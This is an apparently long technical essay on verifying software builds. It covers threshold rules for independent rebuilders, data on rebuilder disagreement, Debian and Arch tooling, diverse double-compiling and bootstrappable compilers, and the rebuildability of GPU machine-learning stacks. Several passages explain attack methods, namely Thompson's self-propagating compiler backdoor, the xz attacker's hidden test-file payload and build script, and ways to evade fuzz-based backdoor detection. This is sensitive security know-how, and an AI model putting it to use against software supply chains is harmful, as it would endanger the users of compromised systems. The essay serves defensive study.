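If an attacker has a probability *p* of corrupting any given builder, and corrupting one makes it no easier to corrupt another, the probability of corrupting all *k* builders is *p*ᵏ. When *p* = 0.05, that probability is 1 in 20 for one builder and 0.05³ = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000, for three.

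Real builders have things in common. If one shared cause, such as a flaw in software they all run, has a probability *q* of defeating every builder at once, the figure becomes

*q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ᵏ.

With *q* = 0.01 and three builders, the probability is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000125 ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 99. A shared weakness that matters only 1% of the time makes the group about 80 times as likely to be defeated as three independent builders. Using six builders would hardly help, because the probability can't fall below *q*. Reducing *q* to 0.001 would lower it to about 1 in 890 with three builders.

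These inputs are illustrative, but whenever *q* is much larger than *p*ᵏ, removing something the builders share helps more than recruiting another builder.

### All of three, or three of five

If a rule requires all of three builders to agree, an attacker has to corrupt all three, but one bad or broken builder can block every release. If it requires three of five, the attacker still needs three but can choose any three, and a release can go ahead without two of the builders. For *n* builders and a threshold of *k*, the probability that an attacker corrupts enough of them is

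Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* builders from *n*. The table again uses *p* = 0.05. It also gives each builder a separate 5% chance of blocking, either because it is broken or because its operator refuses to confirm a good file.

| Rule | Bad file accepted, no shared cause | Bad file accepted, 1% shared cause | Builders needed to block a release | Chance of a block |
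|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% | 2 | 0.73% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.013% | 1.01% | 1 | 14.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 1.00% | 2 | 2.3% |

If rebuilders have no shared cause of failure, requiring three of five to agree is about nine times as likely to let a bad release through as requiring all three of three. With a 1% chance of a shared cause, the two rules are almost equally safe, but requiring all three still blocks one release in seven. If a project can find two more rebuilders, requiring four of five to agree is safer than requiring all three and blocks fewer releases.

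Blocking a release can do harm if the release fixes a security hole. An attacker who can't get a backdoor accepted may settle for keeping users on a vulnerable version. If all three builders must agree before a release is accepted, the attacker needs to control only one of them to do this.

The figures apply to a group like Bitcoin Core's, whose members produce the file themselves. Debian's rebuilders check a file that Debian has already published, so an attacker would also need to corrupt the official build machine or the download.

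### What builders can share

Builders who are separate in one way may still be connected in another. If ten volunteers in ten countries all download the same compiler, they are no better protected against a backdoor in it than one volunteer would be.

| What builders share | How one fault could reach them all | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | One person or employer controls every machine | Unrelated organisations, preferably in different countries |
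| Cloud provider | The provider's staff, or an intruder there, can alter the machines | Different providers, or machines on the operators' own premises |
| Base image | Every build starts from a system with the same backdoor | Images that each operator makes separately |
| Rebuild software | One flaw lets a malicious package take over each rebuilder | Rebuild tools by different programmers |
| Dependency mirror | The mirror gives everyone the same altered library | Several mirrors, checked against hashes from the original build |
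| Processor | A flaw in one maker's chips affects every build | Chips from different makers |
| Compiler binary | The compiler adds the same code everywhere | Compilers that operators build from source by different routes |

Participants at a 2024 meeting asked how closely rebuilders should copy one another and how much they should vary their set-ups to earn more trust (Reproducible Builds, 2024). Rebuilders can't vary everything, because they need the same compiler version to get identical bytes. Different operators, cloud providers and chips shouldn't change the output of a reproducible build, so these are the easiest things to vary. The participants also noted that varied hardware is expensive for one organisation to buy, which is a reason to pool resources.

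Several parties run Debian's known rebuilders, including two companies, Visar Systems and Evolix. But the Debian Wiki lists these rebuilders as installations of one program, rebuilderd. Arch Linux's rebuilders use it too, and Reproducible Builds announced in July 2026 that a new page of results for OpenWrt, an operating system for routers, also uses it. A serious flaw in rebuilderd could therefore affect the checks on several operating systems at once.

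Debian's rebuilders also depend on snapshot.debian.org for old compilers and libraries. According to the 2024 notes, the packages there were not signed, and the key for the archive's signed index had expired. Debian's .buildinfo files identify each tool by version, not by hash, so an intruder who controlled the archive might be able to give every rebuilder an altered compiler with the right version number. The participants suggested recording the hashes. Debian's package installer, apt, already checks each package's hash when it downloads the package, but then discards the hash.

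A rebuilder's signature also doesn't prove that it built anything. The published file's hash is public, so a lazy or dishonest operator could sign that hash without rebuilding the file. This is harder in Tor Browser's system because, according to the same notes, its builders start without a known hash to match.

### How often rebuilders disagree

In May 2026 cen, a volunteer who runs a rebuilder, compared its results with those of others. *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch* (cen, 2026) lists 29 Arch Linux packages and 36 Debian packages that matched on cen's machine but not on at least one other rebuilder. Many more matched elsewhere but failed on cen's machine, probably because of faults in its set-up. A rule requiring every rebuilder to agree would have blocked all of these packages.

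cen also looked for packages that two rebuilders had both confirmed but with different hashes. Since each rebuilder compares its result with the published file, such a case could mean that Debian's or Arch's servers had given them different files under the same name. cen found none.

Rebuilder operators had no automatic way to compare their results package by package until cen wrote one in a weekend. Before that, two rebuilders could report the same percentage of matching packages without either operator knowing whether they were the same packages. cen also proposed marking each package with either the number of rebuilders that confirm it or a warning that they disagree.

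### Why missing records defeat the check

A deterministic build is a function *B* that always gives the same artifact for the same source *s*, environment *e* and instructions *i*:

*a* = *B*(*s*, *e*, *i*).

A rebuilder who has to guess the environment and uses *e*′ instead of *e* will compute *B*(*s*, *e*′, *i*). This may differ from *a* even though the build is deterministic and nobody has tampered with it, so the rebuilder can't conclude anything about the publisher from the mismatch.

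*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in four public registries where programmers share code: Crates.io for the language Rust, npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. Package authors usually build and upload the packages themselves, so the registry has no full record of how they were built. The researchers tried to automatically rebuild the latest version of 34,005 packages, using only the package, its registry entry, any provenance and the linked source repository.

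They counted a package as verified if the rebuilt file was identical, if only archive details such as dates differed, or if the remaining differences were in a fixed list of files and fields that don't run as code. This is more lenient than a bit-for-bit comparison. For packages without provenance, the results were:

| Registry | Rebuilds that reached a comparison | Share of those verified |
|---|---|---|
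| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% |

The share of packages verified end to end, including those with provenance, ranged from 25% to 80% across the registries. The shares for whole registries are probably lower, because the researchers left out packages with no usable link to their source, which made up 14.7% to 42.4% of each registry. But a better tool might verify some packages that theirs could not.

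Random variation explains little of this. The researchers built each package twice, and between 93% and 100% of the pairs were identical, depending on the registry. Both builds ran on the same server, so this test would miss differences between machines. But when the researchers traced the causes of mismatches in 134 packages, 61% of the causes were unrecorded tool versions, or source changes or generated files that came from a release script. For example, the developer of the Python package tidesurf had used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython. The source didn't specify a version, so the rebuild used 3.2.6 and produced different code.

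Finding the right source is also difficult. Many projects label the revision behind each release, but the label can be missing or wrong. Reproducible Builds describes a test of 2,984 Python packages in which methods that relied on these labels failed for 15% of the packages. Auditors would have had to search 10.3 million revisions to make up for the failures, but a tool that matched the files' contents reduced this to under 65,000.

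Provenance names the source revision, but using it helped only a little. Packages with provenance verified more often, mostly because the projects that publish it also have better build habits. When Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without using the provenance, it raised the share verified by at most 3.6 percentage points, and for RubyGems the share fell slightly. One reason is that some release scripts edit the source and save a new revision before publishing, while the provenance names the revision that started the script. Running the original release scripts again improved the result for only 5 of 210 packages.

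The researchers also compared their tool with Google's OSS Rebuild on 600 packages. Theirs verified 55% and Google's 26%, though Google's might have done better with more configuration. Both tools verified only 20% of the packages, while at least one verified 61%. A registry that required both to succeed would reject two-thirds of the packages that at least one could verify. Using different rebuild software reduces the risk of a shared flaw, but with records this poor it also makes the threshold much harder to reach.

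Records can become less complete even when a project is trying to improve security. Arch Linux used to build many programs from archives their authors had prepared. In 2024 someone hid a backdoor in the archives of the compression program xz, and Arch began taking source code directly from public repositories, where changes are easier to trace. As kpcyrd (2026) explains in *Grep not actually reproducible on Arch*, the repositories of many GNU programs don't include translations, so the grep build had to download them and later stopped matching. Arch's repaired instructions take the code from the repository and the translations from the archive.

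### What F-Droid and Nix add

The app store F-Droid publishes its build instructions but kept no record of which version of Debian it used to build each app. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, inferred the version from the publication date. About 79% of the app versions they tested still built and matched. For 34 of the failed builds, the researchers worked out the right version of Debian by hand, and 20 of those builds then succeeded. A one-line record would have saved that work, but it would not have fixed most of the failures, which were caused by missing dependencies.

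These were also the easier cases. F-Droid's catalogue had 80,139 versions, and 44,967 of them had no verification result. Most of the missing results were for older apps, and by 2025 the verification server covered nearly all new ones.

Nix, a package manager for Linux and macOS, keeps better records. Each package has a recipe, identified by a hash, that specifies the exact software used to build it. Nanni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than 99% of Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 could still be built, and think this is probably because Nix preserves build environments so well.

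*Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) uses these recipes to collect results from many builders. When a participant's computer finishes building a package, Lila signs the hashes of the recipe and the output and sends them to a central server. Anyone can then see whether builders who followed the same recipe got the same output. A trial with a small group of users collected more than 150,000 reports, and the Nix community is gradually adopting the system.

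Lila spreads the work among more operators, but they may still download the same compilers, because Nix, like Guix, offers prebuilt packages from a central store. An operator's report would be better evidence of independence if it also listed which tools the operator had compiled and which they had downloaded.

### Why a mismatch may not lead to action

When harmless mismatches are common, people have little reason to investigate each one. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have corrupted one package in a million, and that 2.8% of honest packages also fail to match, as in the May 2026 figures for Debian 14 on ordinary PCs. Only about one mismatch in 28,000 would be an attack. If only one honest package in 10,000 failed to match, about one mismatch in 100 would be an attack, and investigating every mismatch would be worthwhile. kpcyrd likewise warns in *rebuilderd* that a failed rebuild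 is more likely to come from an unpredictable build than from an attack.

Rebuilders' results can be used to block a package at two points, before the project releases it or before a user's computer installs it. Participants in the 2024 meeting advised projects to decide early which to use. Blocking the release protects all users, including those who have never heard of rebuilders, but it lets the project choose which rebuilders to trust. A check on the user's computer leaves that choice to the user, who may not know any of them.

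In October 2025, Méndez Veiga and Hänggi knew of no package manager or app store that used rebuilders' results. In May 2026, Debian introduced a rule that blocks packages its own rebuild service can't reproduce. This is the clearest evidence that results now count, because the rule affects packages whether or not their developers care about reproducibility. But it depends on one service, so the calculations for several builders don't yet apply to it.

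### Checks on the user's computer

The program repro-threshold checks on the user's own machine that enough rebuilders have confirmed a package. kpcyrd (2025) explains in *repro-threshold v0.1.0 released* that the program takes over the step in which apt downloads a package. The user lists trusted rebuilders and chooses how many must confirm the package. The program then requests signed statements from them and refuses the package if too few have confirmed it. Since version 0.25.0 of rebuilderd, released in September 2025, each rebuilder has signed its statements with a long-term key, which lets users recognise the rebuilders they have chosen.

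The user has to trust that the chosen rebuilders won't collude. The program's documentation, *repro-threshold 0.1.0*, warns of colluding groups that exceed the threshold, but a group that just reaches it is also dangerous. The documentation also warns that the rebuilders can see which packages a user is interested in.

Nobody can yet run a complete Debian or Arch system using only reproducible packages, so the program has a "blindly trust" list for exceptions such as the Linux kernel. Users can therefore apply the rule to most of their software but exempt the kernel, which has the most control over the machine.

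The check can leave users worse off if an attacker stops rebuilders from confirming a good file, because users then miss an update that apt would otherwise have installed. The documentation's claim that users are no worse off even if someone breaks the check completely does apply to forged confirmations, since apt still checks Debian's signature. Security updates are the most likely to be held up. According to notes from a 2025 session on rebuilderd, published by Reproducible Builds, Debian doesn't provide the .buildinfo files for these updates until the next point release, a periodic collection of fixes. Rebuilders may therefore lack the records they need to confirm an urgent update.

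The number of rebuilders that confirm a package can also change after a user installs it. Reproducible Builds' *User verification* gives the example of a package that two-thirds of builders confirm at first and only one-third confirm later, and raises the question of whether the user's system has become unsafe. In the discussion of grep, kpcyrd answered that the early confirmations still count unless the rebuilders colluded. That is right when the later failures come from a changed download or a missing library, because an honest rebuild from clean source wouldn't have matched a corrupted file unless the same fault had affected both builds. But an auditor a year later may be unable to repeat the check and would then have to rely on the old statements.

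There is little evidence that many people use repro-threshold. Its documentation describes it as "very experimental". When it was released, it did not yet work with Arch's package manager, although an earlier tool had offered a simpler version of the check on Arch since 2022. According to Debian's *rust-repro-threshold 0.1.0-1*, kpcyrd has submitted the program for inclusion, which would make it easier to install on Debian.

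### Public logs of rebuild results

A user who collects results from a central server also has to trust the server to show all of them. Lila's server can't forge a participant's signature, but it could hide the one report that disagrees with the others. Malka and Engelen describe the central server as a limitation and leave a fully decentralised design to future work.

A transparency log would make hiding a report much harder. The usual design hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing or removing any record changes the root. To prove that a record is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on the path from that record to the root, and the user recalculates the root from the record and those hashes. Lila has collected 150,000 reports, and a proof for a log of that size needs at most 18 hashes.

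The operator could still show different roots to different people. Other parties, called witnesses, guard against this by comparing roots and checking that each new version of the log only adds to the last. They don't compile anything, so running a witness takes far fewer resources than running a rebuilder.

Participants in the 2024 meeting sketched a record that would contain the type of builder, a hash of the build instructions, a hash of the result and the builder's signature. Users could then look up everyone who had obtained a particular result. They would decide for themselves which packages were acceptable, so a company and a home user could apply different rules to the same records in the log.

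The participants also saw a risk that someone could flood the log with worthless records, which nobody could delete because the log is append-only. Storing only hashes in the log, with the full documents elsewhere, would make it easier to remove private or illegal material. They compared the idea with Certificate Transparency, the public logs of the certificates that identify websites, but thought it would be harder to decide what to admit to a log of rebuild reports. Checking whether a report is true means repeating the build, so the log would have to accept many reports without checking them. If a rebuilder signed a false confirmation, it would stay in the log, though investigators could later see who had signed it.

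## Attacks that every rebuilder would reproduce

A threshold rule protects users as long as honest rebuilders get a different hash from corrupted ones. They all get the same hash if the malicious code is in the source they all compile or in a compiler they all use. Every rebuilder then confirms the bad file, so adding more rebuilders doesn't help.

### A compiler that preserves its own backdoor

Developers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need a working copy of the compiler to build the next version. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained how that copy can keep a backdoor alive after every trace of it has gone from the source code. The attack takes three steps:

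1. The attacker adds two routines to the compiler's source. One recognises the program that checks passwords at login and adds a secret way in. The other recognises the compiler's own source and adds both routines to the new compiler.
2. The attacker compiles this source once and installs the result.
3. The attacker restores the original source.

Anyone who then reads the source will find nothing wrong. But compiling it with the installed compiler produces another compiler with both routines, and the same happens with each later version.

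*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) reports that Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. He had also altered the disassembler, a tool for reading compiled programs, to hide the change. Karger and Schell had described the problem ten years earlier in a security study of the Multics operating system.

Ordinary rebuilding doesn't detect a backdoored compiler. Debian's rebuilders install the compiler version named in the official .buildinfo file, so if that version has a backdoor, they all install it. A common self-test for GCC and other compilers doesn't help either. Developers compile the compiler with itself, repeat this with the result, and check that successive copies are identical. A backdoored compiler can pass because it inserts the same backdoor into each copy.

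Compilers have been attacked in practice. In 2009 researchers found a virus, Induc, that altered installations of the Delphi compiler so that they infected every program they compiled. A long-lasting backdoor is harder to make, because it has to recognise versions of the compiler that nobody has written yet. If the source changes too much, the backdoor may stop copying itself or cause errors that give it away. Wheeler thinks attackers could get around this by including several ways of recognising the compiler, or by returning to machines they already control to add new ones.

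### Checking a compiler with a different compiler

Wheeler's defence, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to test whether the first one matches its source. Let *A* be the compiler under test, *s* its published source, and *T* a different compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, *A*'s developers built it from *s* using *A* itself. The tester then does the following:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. This shows that the tester has the right source and settings and that the build is repeatable.
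2. Compile *s* with *T*, giving a new compiler *X*. Its bytes differ from *A*'s because *T* translates source code differently, but it should behave as *s* specifies.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with *X*, giving *Y*.
4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit for bit.

If *A* is honest, *A* and *X* are two translations of the same program, so they should give the same output for the same input. When the input is *s*, an honest *A* outputs a copy of itself, and *X* should output that copy too. If c(*s*, *b*) is the program that compiler *b* produces from source *s*, the test is whether

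c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)) = *A*.

| Compilation | If *A* is clean | If *A* has Thompson's backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| *s* with *A* | Identical to *A* | Identical to *A*, because the backdoor copies itself |
| *s* with *T*, giving *X* | Unlike *A*, but behaves the same way | Unlike *A*, and has no backdoor |
| *s* with *X*, giving *Y* | Identical to *A* | Differs from *A* |

If some other compiler built *A*, the tester first compiles that compiler's source with *T* and then uses the result to compile *s*.

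Wheeler gives a formal proof that equality means *A* corresponds to its source, in the sense that it always behaves as the source specifies. It doesn't mean that the source is harmless. The proof also depends on some assumptions:

- *T* must compile *s* correctly and must not insert the same backdoor as *A*. It can have other faults.
- The compiler must give the same output every time, and its source must not rely on behaviour that the programming language leaves undefined.
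- The tester must have the exact source of *A*, including any libraries that become part of it.
- The operating system, the hardware and the program that compares the files must not falsify the result.

Harmless problems can easily break the equality. When Wheeler tested the small compiler tcc, the obstacles included a defect in how it converted 8-bit values and a problem with certain floating-point constants. GCC, a much larger compiler, failed many times, with difficulties that included a directory name and a support library. Both eventually passed. The method also detected a Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor. Debian's current GCC build would probably fail the test because it uses profile-guided optimization.

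Ordinary rebuilders must all use the same compiler, because different compilers would produce different bytes. With double-compiling, one tester can use *T*₁ and another *T*₂, and both should still end up with *A*. An attacker then has to corrupt *A* and every compiler that anyone uses to test it. *T* can also be slow, since nobody needs it for daily work. Wheeler suggests using a compiler with a proof of correctness, even if it lacks the optimizations that people want in an everyday compiler.

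Users who trust someone else to run the test don't need the source code. But the tester does, so nobody outside NVIDIA can apply the method to the company's closed GPU compilers.

### Building compilers from a 357-byte seed

Double-compiling tests an existing compiler, whereas bootstrappable builds avoid the need for one by starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect and using it to build larger ones. Developers from Guix, NixOS, NetBSD and other projects discussed the idea at a 2016 workshop. The notes, in Reproducible Builds' *Bootstrapping I*, describe a problem that grows with each new language whose compiler is written in itself, because each adds another compiled program to trust. The participants also rejected the shortcut of starting from compiler-generated C code, which they did not regard as source.

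Since 2022 it has been possible to build Guix's compilers from a seed of 357 bytes. Written out, that is 714 hexadecimal digits, or less than half a printed page. In outline, the chain is:

```
357-byte program that turns hexadecimal digits into machine code
  -> simple assemblers
  -> a compiler for a small part of the language C
  -> GNU Mes, which includes a larger C compiler
  -> Tiny C Compiler (tcc)
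  -> old versions of GCC
  -> current GCC, and from there other compilers
```

Each program is just capable enough to build the next. The old versions of GCC are necessary because 4.7 was the last one that a plain C compiler could build. Later versions are written in C++. Developers have to keep software from more than a decade ago working, and the old versions may not support newer processors. The workshop participants suggested emulating an older processor when this happens, which takes computing time but avoids adding another compiled program.

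Other languages have their own chains, which can break. In 2016 Guix built its Java system starting from GCJ, GCC's Java compiler. GCC's developers deleted GCJ that October, and the participants proposed maintaining it themselves so that people could still build Java from source.

Even with a 357-byte seed, builders have to trust the processor and its firmware, an operating system kernel that somebody has already compiled, and the program that starts each step of the chain. Thompson warned in 1984 that backdoors get harder to detect at lower levels, down to the instructions inside the processor. Builders also have to trust the source code of every program in the chain. Someone can read the seed in an afternoon, but old versions of GCC are enormous, and few people have any reason to review them now.

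Builders get this protection only if they run the chain. Bitcoin Core's builders, for instance, can download Guix's ready-made tools instead. Avoiding such downloads is practical for at least some systems. Reproducible Builds (2025) reported in December that Arnout Engelen had reproduced the minimal installation image of NixOS, a Linux system based on Nix, without its archive of compiled packages.

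A compiler built from the seed can also serve as *T*, which combines bootstrapping with double-compiling. If the result matches a compiler that came from somewhere else, any backdoor would have to be in both, in their shared source, or in the machine that ran the test.

### The xz backdoor

Even a perfect compiler will translate malicious source faithfully. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used the compression library xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). On some Linux systems, the OpenSSH program that accepts remote logins also loaded it. In 2024, someone who had become a maintainer of xz used the library to give themselves a secret way into such systems.

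The attacker spent more than two years gaining the project's trust. William Enck's keynote *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2026) dates the attacker's account to 2021 and the first contribution to that October. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) describes how the attacker then took over more and more of the project. The attacker moved the project to GitHub, the code-hosting site, in December 2022 and moved its website there in January 2024. *Wolves in the Repository* dates the attacker's first release to December 2022, but Enck dates it to December 2023.

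Version 5.6.0, released on 24 February 2024, contained the backdoor. The attacker had hidden the malicious code in compressed files that looked like test data. During the build, an altered script extracted the code and linked it into the library. On 4 March the backdoor caused errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The attacker changed the test files and released version 5.6.1 five days later. The backdoor was discovered on 28 March, after it made programs run unusually slowly, and Debian went back to an older version the same day.

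The test files that hid the xz backdoor's code were in the public repository, but the script that activated it was only in the release archive. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes the backdoor as embedded in the repository, which is true only of the hidden code. A rebuilder who started from the same archive would have run the script and produced the same backdoored library, and the hashes would have matched.

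### Comparing a release with its history

Someone who compared the xz archive with the repository revision it was supposed to come from would have found the following:

| Files | In the archive | In the repository | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files with the hidden code | Yes | Yes, with the same bytes | Match |
| build-to-host.m4, the script that started the extraction | Yes | No | Extra file |
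| Other generated build files | Yes | No | Extra files, normally harmless |

The comparison would have listed the malicious script among many legitimate files. C projects often add generated files to their archives so that people can build the program without installing extra tools. A checker would also have had to regenerate these files to single out the altered script. The genuine build-to-host.m4 comes from a public collection of build scripts, so a fresh copy would have differed from the attacker's.

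A simple comparison can be enough to reveal tampering when two copies should be identical. Wheeler recounts that in 2003 someone tried to add two malicious lines to the Linux kernel, using "=" where a reader would expect "==". The project's tools immediately reported a discrepancy, and the developers soon recognised the lines as an attack.

Developers can make release archives equally easy to check by generating them reproducibly. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (Josefsson, 2025) describes an automated service that rebuilds archives from their repositories and gets identical files for releases of five programs, including InetUtils and GNU SASL. Josefsson published all five releases and took care to make them reproducible. He believes that packagers of other software check the differences by hand or trust the original developers.

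For Python packages, even finding the revision to compare with can be difficult. In *No Snake Oil*, Jens Dietrich and three colleagues used two tools to identify the source of each release. The tools agreed on both repository and revision for 96.3% of the releases that both could rebuild. VCAligner, a method by Yan Li and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, indexes the file contents in a project's history and looks for the revision that matches the release, without relying on version labels.

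In VCAligner's 2026 evaluation, as summarised by Reproducible Builds, this cut the number of revisions to audit from more than 10.3 million to fewer than 65,000, or about 22 per package.

VCAligner also separates files added to a release from files whose contents were changed, which would put xz's extra script in the first group. But the evaluation's main figures measure how much is left to audit, not how many attacks auditors would catch, and Python releases contain different kinds of generated files from xz's.

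Some of these additions contain code that people can't easily read. According to Reproducible Builds, about 12,500 Python packages include cache files, which hold a compiled form of the source. Marc Ohm and colleagues showed that an attacker can put malicious code in such a file while leaving the readable source unchanged. They found no malware that used this method. A rebuild that copied the cache file from the published source archive would still match.

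### Debian's checks on source packages

Debian's rebuilders start from a source package, which a Debian developer assembles from the original authors' code. In December 2025, Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum announced orig-check, a service that tests this step. It follows the package's instructions for obtaining the original archive and compares the result with the archive Debian distributes. Reproducible Builds explains that, without such a check, a Debian developer can upload an altered archive, and people may blame the original authors for any malicious change.

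In *new service*, Desportes (2025), a packager, welcomed the check and admitted using the gap to restore a folder of tests missing from a release. Desportes meant no harm, but xz's attacker had hidden the backdoor in test files. Desportes also listed results that needed explaining, such as archives with identical contents but different bytes, packages whose maintainer had intentionally removed files, and old versions that the service couldn't find.

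In March 2026 Nussbaum announced debaudit, which combines orig-check with git2dsc, a tool that checks whether a source package matches its Debian maintainer's repository. Nussbaum had suggested in January that Debian hold back packages whose results got worse. Another developer objected that a download can fail for reasons outside Debian's control, and that the tools used the latest packaging software instead of the version that had made the package. The version difference had already caused a false alarm for GLib, a widely used library, when two versions of a packaging tool wrote the same information differently.

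Neither check would necessarily have caught the xz backdoor. The attacker published the malicious archive as the official release, so if Debian's instructions pointed to that archive, orig-check would have found a match. Debian maintainers often import release archives into their own repositories, in which case git2dsc would have found a match too. These tools are better at detecting changes made by a Debian developer than changes made by the original authors.

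Ian Jackson's *Debian's git transition* (2025) proposes a more direct remedy, in which packagers stop importing release archives and take the code from the original authors' public repository. tag2upload, a service introduced in 2025, lets a developer release a package by signing a revision in the repository, and then makes the source package. If Debian had packaged xz this way, it would not have received the altered script, and the hidden code would have stayed inactive.

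An attacker could respond by putting the script in the repository. That is riskier because other developers can see each change as it arrives, but it works if nobody reads the change or understands what it does.

### Malicious changes that reviewers approve

If a malicious change gets through review, the repository, the archive and every rebuild all match. Double-compiling doesn't help, because the program does what its source specifies. Wheeler describes an attacker who puts a backdoor in a compiler's own source, waits for people to build a corrupted compiler from it, and then removes the evidence from the source in a later version. Double-compiling can detect this if someone tests the newer compiler against its clean source, but not if they test only the version whose source openly contained the backdoor.

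*Human-Certified Module Repositories* proposes having several people review each component, testing how it behaves, and monitoring contributors for suspicious activity. Requiring a second reviewer would have made the xz attack harder. But the reviewers' accounts would need to belong to different people, and those people would need to examine build scripts and test data as carefully as the program itself.

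Automated tests can find some of what reviewers miss. Kokkonis and colleagues built Lily, which runs a program on many generated inputs and records the kinds of request it makes to the operating system. Lily reports an input if the new version responds with a combination of requests that is unusual for that version and that the old version doesn't make on the same input. In a tampered version of vsFTPd, a file server, logging in with the username ":)" opened a hidden way to control the machine. The requests involved in opening it stand out because a normal login doesn't make them.

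The researchers tested Lily on 13 projects, allowing ten minutes for each run. On average, it detected 90% of backdoored commits and 83% of backdoored releases. It also raised false alarms for 0.2% of safe commits and 4.3% of safe releases. If each of Debian's 42,000 source packages had one new release, a 4.3% rate would mean about 1,800 false alarms. Somebody also has to write code for each project that feeds the generated inputs to the program.

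An attacker may be able to prevent the test from reaching the backdoor. Kokkonis and colleagues examine five ways to evade Lily, including interfering with the testing itself, and propose defences. The xz attacker had already tried something similar in June 2023 when, according to Enck, the attacker changed how Google's testing service built xz, turning off a feature that the backdoor would later use. Kokkonis and colleagues think Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, but xz is not one of them.

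### Whether source review should come first

Sceptics conclude from cases like these that projects should put effort into source review and maintainers before reproducible builds. Known attacks give this view some support. Kokkonis and colleagues discuss four backdoors in open-source projects. Intruders replaced the release archives of ProFTPD in 2010 and vsFTPd in 2011, others added malicious commits to the programming language PHP in 2021, and the xz backdoor followed in 2024. In all four cases, a rebuild from the compromised source would have matched.

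Sceptics can also argue that attackers will use the easiest route, and that people are often easier to attack than build machines. Enck lists stolen passwords, expired internet domains and the takeover of whole projects among the methods now in use. Maintainers had abandoned about 15% of widely used npm packages, and only 18% of the projects that depended on those packages removed them. Malicious npm and Python packages mostly rely on scripts that run during installation, and a rebuilder would reproduce those scripts.

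Reproducible builds also take a lot of work. Debian's contributors needed more than a decade and over 4,000 bug fixes to make most of its packages reproducible, while xz depended on very few people. Reviewing source code also finds ordinary mistakes, which reproducible builds don't catch, and it can expose old backdoors. Wheeler describes a hidden account that had been in the InterBase database since about 1994, and that developers found less than six months after the database's source became public in 2000. Automated review is making such discoveries easier. Enck cites Anthropic's report from February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 500 serious vulnerabilities without specific guidance.

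Source review protects users only if the program they run comes from the reviewed source. The SolarWinds intruders changed the code after review, so better reviewers would not have stopped them. As review gets easier, checking that programs match their source becomes more valuable, because an attacker who can no longer hide a backdoor in the source has more reason to attack the builder. Some build attacks may also have gone unnoticed, since such attacks leave nothing in the source for a reviewer to find. The people who fix timestamps in Debian packages also might not be able or willing to review a compression library.

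The sceptics are right about a project like xz, where one person could add code and publish a release with little scrutiny. A second maintainer who reads every change would help such a project more than another rebuilder. The builder is more likely to be the weak point in a project whose code already gets careful review.

Reproducible builds also push attackers towards methods that leave evidence. The intruders at SolarWinds put the original source file back after each build, whereas the xz attacker's dated commits stayed in the public repository, where investigators could use them to reconstruct much of what had happened.

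## What can be rebuilt in CUDA and large machine-learning stacks, and what it costs

Many large AI models run on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA supplies part of the GPU software only in compiled form, so rebuilders can't repeat those builds. They can rebuild much of the rest of the serving stack, which is the software a company uses to answer requests with a trained model. But a match proves less when everyone has used the same closed compiler.

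### Same files or same numbers

Rebuilders need PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running AI models, to be "reproducible" only in the sense that building it twice gives the same files. People also use the word to mean that running it twice gives the same numbers.

Two identical copies of PyTorch can give different numbers because a GPU may add numbers in a different order each time. Computers round the result of each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* may differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases or types of hardware, according to its *Reproducibility* (2026). It can also time several methods for the same operation and use the fastest, which may differ between runs.

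Matching numbers don't show that two programs are the same either. A copy with a backdoor could answer every question correctly while sending the model's weights to an intruder.

Making a model's numerical results identical on every run slows it down. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab traced much of the variation to the number of requests a server happens to process together. The company rewrote three basic operations so that this number no longer affected the results, and a small model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs. The overhead was about 61.5%, which the developers of the serving program SGLang later reduced to about 34%. Reproducible builds don't cause this slowdown, because they normally leave the calculations unchanged.

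### Which layers can be rebuilt

| Layer | What it does | Licence | Can someone with the source rebuild it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python packages without compiled parts | Handle requests and text | Mostly open source | Yes |
| PyTorch or JAX (a similar library from Google), code for the main processor | Organises the calculation | Open source | Yes |
| GPU code in PyTorch, and a company's own | Does the calculation | Open source, or the company's own | Yes, with a closed compiler |
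| NCCL | Moves data between GPUs | Open source | Yes, with a closed compiler |
| nvcc | Compiles code for the GPU | Proprietary | Only NVIDIA |
| cuBLAS and cuDNN | Multiply matrices and run common neural-network operations | Proprietary | Only NVIDIA |
| Driver, the part inside the Linux kernel | Controls the GPU | Open source (MIT and GPL) | Yes |
| Driver, the part that programs load | Sends code to the GPU and can compile it | Proprietary | Only NVIDIA |
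| GPU firmware | Runs on the GPU's own control processors | Proprietary | Only NVIDIA |

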